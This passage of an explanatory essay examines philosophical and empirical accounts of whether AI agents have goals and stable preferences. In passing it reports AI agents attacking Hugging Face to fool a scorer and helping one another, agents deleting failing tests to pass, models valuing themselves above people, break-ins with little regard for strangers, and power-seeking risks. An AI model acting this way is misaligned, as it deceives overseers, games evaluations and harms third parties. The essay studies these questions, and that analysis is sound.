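The main example is a mouse that can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns of this, it should switch. They can also test what the mouse is after by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in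 the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues don't generally count a program trained by trial and reward as an agent once its training has ended. They do count the training process, because it would have produced a different program in a different environment.

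A coding agent's parameters don't change while it works either, but it reads the results of its actions. If the command that runs the tests started to delete files, and the agent noticed or read a warning, it would most likely stop using the command. It therefore seems to meet this criterion for having a goal, much as a person would. To identify the goal, an experimenter could tell the agent that the tests are faulty and that working code will fail them. An agent that still changed the code to satisfy the tests would be trying to pass them rather than to write working code.

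Anthropic did something similar when it restarted its models partway through the break-ins described earlier. The results suggest that possible harm to strangers had little influence on what Mythos 5 did. Such experiments can mislead if the experimenter measures the wrong things. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the real goal is missing from the variables, their method will label one of that goal's causes as the goal.

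Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, looks at how a system learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two well-known programs. AlexNet learned to classify images by guessing a label and then receiving the correct one, and its guess had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, and each move affected what it saw next. It therefore had to learn moves that earned nothing immediately but made a high score possible later. After each move *a* in a situation *s*, it adjusted its estimate of the move's value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), in the direction of

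*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best move in the new situation, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a move has no immediate reward, the best next move is worth 10, *γ* is 0.9 and the current estimate for the move is 2. The result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises. In this way, a reward raises the estimates for the moves that led to it. Butlin argues that this sensitivity to later rewards makes DQN an agent in a minimal sense, while AlexNet only performs a function, as a heart does.

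A language model that has only learned to predict a fixed body of text would presumably have no goals by this standard, because it resembles AlexNet in both respects. A coding agent would have goals if its developer had also trained it by trial and reward on tasks with many steps. Its goal would be whatever earned the reward in training, which may differ from what the user wants.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. Dung thinks this is too generous. In the traditional philosophical sense, acting for reasons requires beliefs, and probably also the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

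Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. Four of them resemble the criteria used earlier to classify products, and the fifth is acting for reasons. The coding agent is clearly goal-directed and can plan. It changes files directly, but often under supervision, which Dung would class as low efficacy. It has little autonomy in Dung's sense because it starts only when someone sends it a request. An OpenClaw agent would have somewhat more because a timer starts it. It is hard to judge whether the coding agent acts for reasons. It writes out reasons and revises them, but these may not determine its actions.

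*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets a much more demanding standard, based on biology. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because its chemistry builds its own membrane and it will die if it finds nothing to eat. By this standard, the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease are not actions, because they follow no norm. A kitten warming up against its mother isn't acting either, because the mother does the warming.

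*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies these conditions to language models and concludes that the models neither produce themselves nor generate their own norms, and only partly meet the condition about being an active source. The coding agent also falls short, because repairing the login code does nothing to keep the agent running. The company that hosts it will pay for the electricity whether or not the repair works. The conditions don't exclude machines in principle. An agent that had to earn the money for its own servers would come closer to meeting them.

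| Account | Is the coding agent an agent? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | A simpler description that predicts its behaviour as well |
| Kenton and colleagues | Probably | Carrying on as before after learning that an action has a new effect |
| Butlin | Yes, if trained by trial and reward over many steps | Training only on fixed examples |
| Dung | Yes, with little autonomy | A loss of all goal-directed behaviour |
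| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Having to act in order to keep existing |

People could agree on every fact about the coding agent and still disagree about these verdicts, because the accounts answer different questions. Dennett and Kenton ask what a system will do, while Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether anything is at stake for it. Of these accounts, only Barandiaran and colleagues' explains why failure matters to a bacterium and not to a coding agent. But it doesn't help much in predicting what a machine will do, since it counts a bacterium as an agent and excludes the programs that attacked Hugging Face. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn that dismissing language models as simple statistical machines leads people to overlook the models' real capacities and risks.

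### Do language models have stable preferences?

If a system has goals of its own that go beyond a single task, it should prefer roughly the same things whenever someone asks. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

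They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1%.

The researchers also gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, which varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

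*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report cases in which models valued themselves above people.

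The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers are orderly, but weaker evidence that the models want anything. A model that only reported what it had learned most people prefer would also give consistent answers. Combining the answers from both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent.

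*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models for stable preferences by giving them choices between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons, then swapping the order of the options. For several model families, at horizons of one to five years, the swap changed the answer more than half the time. A coin toss would give the same answer twice half the time, so these models must have been choosing largely by position. People's answers also vary with how a question is framed, so some instability is compatible with having preferences, but choices that depend on which option comes first are very weak evidence of a preference for either option.

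A model's choices also depend on the purpose of the text it is writing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models choose between countries in five contexts, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Changing the context shifted the choices far more than rewording the question did. The researchers tested rewording on the open-weight model most sensitive to context, asking it 63,000 questions for each wording. These covered all 105 pairs of 15 countries, with each pair compared 20 times on each of six traits in each of the five contexts.

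*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict this. It tested preferences among numbers, names and cities, and found that changing the prompt could make a preference appear or disappear, an effect larger than chance would explain. The two results are probably compatible. The study of countries reworded its prompts without changing their meaning, while the prompts in the other study differed more, with some using decisive or judgemental words and others aesthetic ones. Models may also have weaker preferences about numbers than about countries.

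A model's stated values are also a poor guide to its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) had models rank 16 values and compared the rankings with the models' choices in particular cases. It then gave each model its own ranking as an instruction. A few small models became more consistent with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models tested. The paper cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which such instructions improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

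Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that for reasons like these people shouldn't treat language-model agents as normal agents with coherent goals. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them on broad values. But it comes largely from questions about hypothetical choices, and is of little use for judging how steadily an agent pursues a goal once it has a task. Agents that work for hours on a single repair, or spend days on an attack, are coherent enough for the goal to matter while the task lasts.

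### Does an agent only borrow its user's goals?

One argument is that even when an agent pursues a goal steadily, the goal may belong to someone else. On this view, an agent fixing tests for a user wants nothing itself and is only carrying out what the user wants. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly hold that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives".

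The coding agent set itself the subgoal of finding the code that creates sessions, so "pre-programmed" is a poor description of what it did. A defender of the argument can reply that this subgoal only served the user's goal, so the agent borrowed it too.

People also spend much of their lives working toward other people's goals. A bookkeeper who balances a company's accounts is pursuing the company's goal but is still considered an agent. However, the bookkeeper took the job to serve other goals, such as paying the rent, and can resign. A coding agent has no life outside its task, so it can't be doing the task for the sake of something else.

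Barandiaran and colleagues make this difference more precise. They allow norms to come from outside, as social norms do, if the individual takes them up and is affected by success or failure. A bookkeeper who keeps making mistakes, for example, may lose the job. A coding agent that fails starts its next session with the same parameters, although failure did change the model during training. Whether the agent meets the condition therefore depends on whether one considers only the running agent or also the training that produced it. Kenton's verdict on the thermostat depends on the same choice.

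The origin of a goal alone can't settle whether it is a system's own. Nobody chooses to feel hunger, and many people got their ambitions from their parents. Dung argues that an account of agency should allow for goals that come from evolution, design or any other source.

Better evidence comes from cases where the agent's goal conflicts with its user's. An agent with only its user's goal would not delete a failing test to get a passing result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were largely trying to fool a scorer, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. Even assuming that each agent wanted to pass doesn't fully predict what they did, since some risked their own chance of passing to help the others.

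These agents already had goals of their own in the sense that they pursued ends no person had given them or shared. In another sense they may have had none, because they never chose those ends and lost nothing by failing. Drexler's view that AI systems don't want anything is much easier to defend in the second sense. But goals in the first sense are enough for an agent to act against the wishes of the people who run it.

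### Does having a goal mean wanting or feeling?

None of the accounts that count the coding agent as an agent supports the conclusion that it wants things as a person does or is frustrated when it fails, even if it keeps working around obstacles and writes that it wants to finish. Dung deliberately defines all five dimensions without reference to consciousness, so a system could conceivably have the highest degree of every one and experience nothing. Whether such a system could exist in practice is an open question.

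Experiences that feel good or bad may require more than consciousness. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks what features a state needs to do this. Assigning a value to each option is not enough. The game-playing system DQN estimates the value of each move, and these estimates seem like a simple candidate, but a spreadsheet of expected profits also has a number for how good each option is, and few people think a spreadsheet feels anything. Researchers don't agree on what else is needed.

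A model's own statements are weak evidence of whether it has goals. Human writing is full of wants and feelings, and Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 alone learned from text equivalent to about two million books. A model trained on such text would produce sentences about wanting things whether or not it wanted anything. A developer can also train a model to deny having feelings, so a denial is equally weak evidence.

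### Which practical questions depend on the answer?

Harm depends little on whether a system has goals of its own. A homing drone can kill without having any, and an agent that steals a database does the owner the same harm whether its goal was its own or came from someone else. Some researchers worry about a more extreme harm, in which AI systems gather power to pursue goals that people don't share. Dung thinks that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning would all contribute to that danger. None of them requires consciousness or a stake in the outcome. Dung is unsure about the ability to reflect on goals, which might make a system less predictable or less inclined to seek power.

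Predicting what a system will do requires knowing its goals and how stable they are, but not whether it feels anything. If its preferences shift with context, a developer should test it in the setting where it will work, with the same instructions and tools, rather than rely on asking it about its values in a chat window.

How people should treat these systems depends much more on whether they have experiences. According to Dung, most philosophers who write about moral status (whether a being matters morally for its own sake) tie it to the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Others think some forms of agency could be enough even without consciousness. Dung takes no side, but argues that merely pursuing a goal isn't enough, and that the ability to reflect on one's own interests and endorse them is a more plausible candidate.

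Responsibility is partly separate from the question of whether an agent has goals. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an agent that learns by trial and reward could be morally responsible, in the sense that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate. That surely depends on the kind of agent. But a developer is still responsible if its agents have goals of their own, just as employers can be liable for what their employees do at work even though employees have their own goals.
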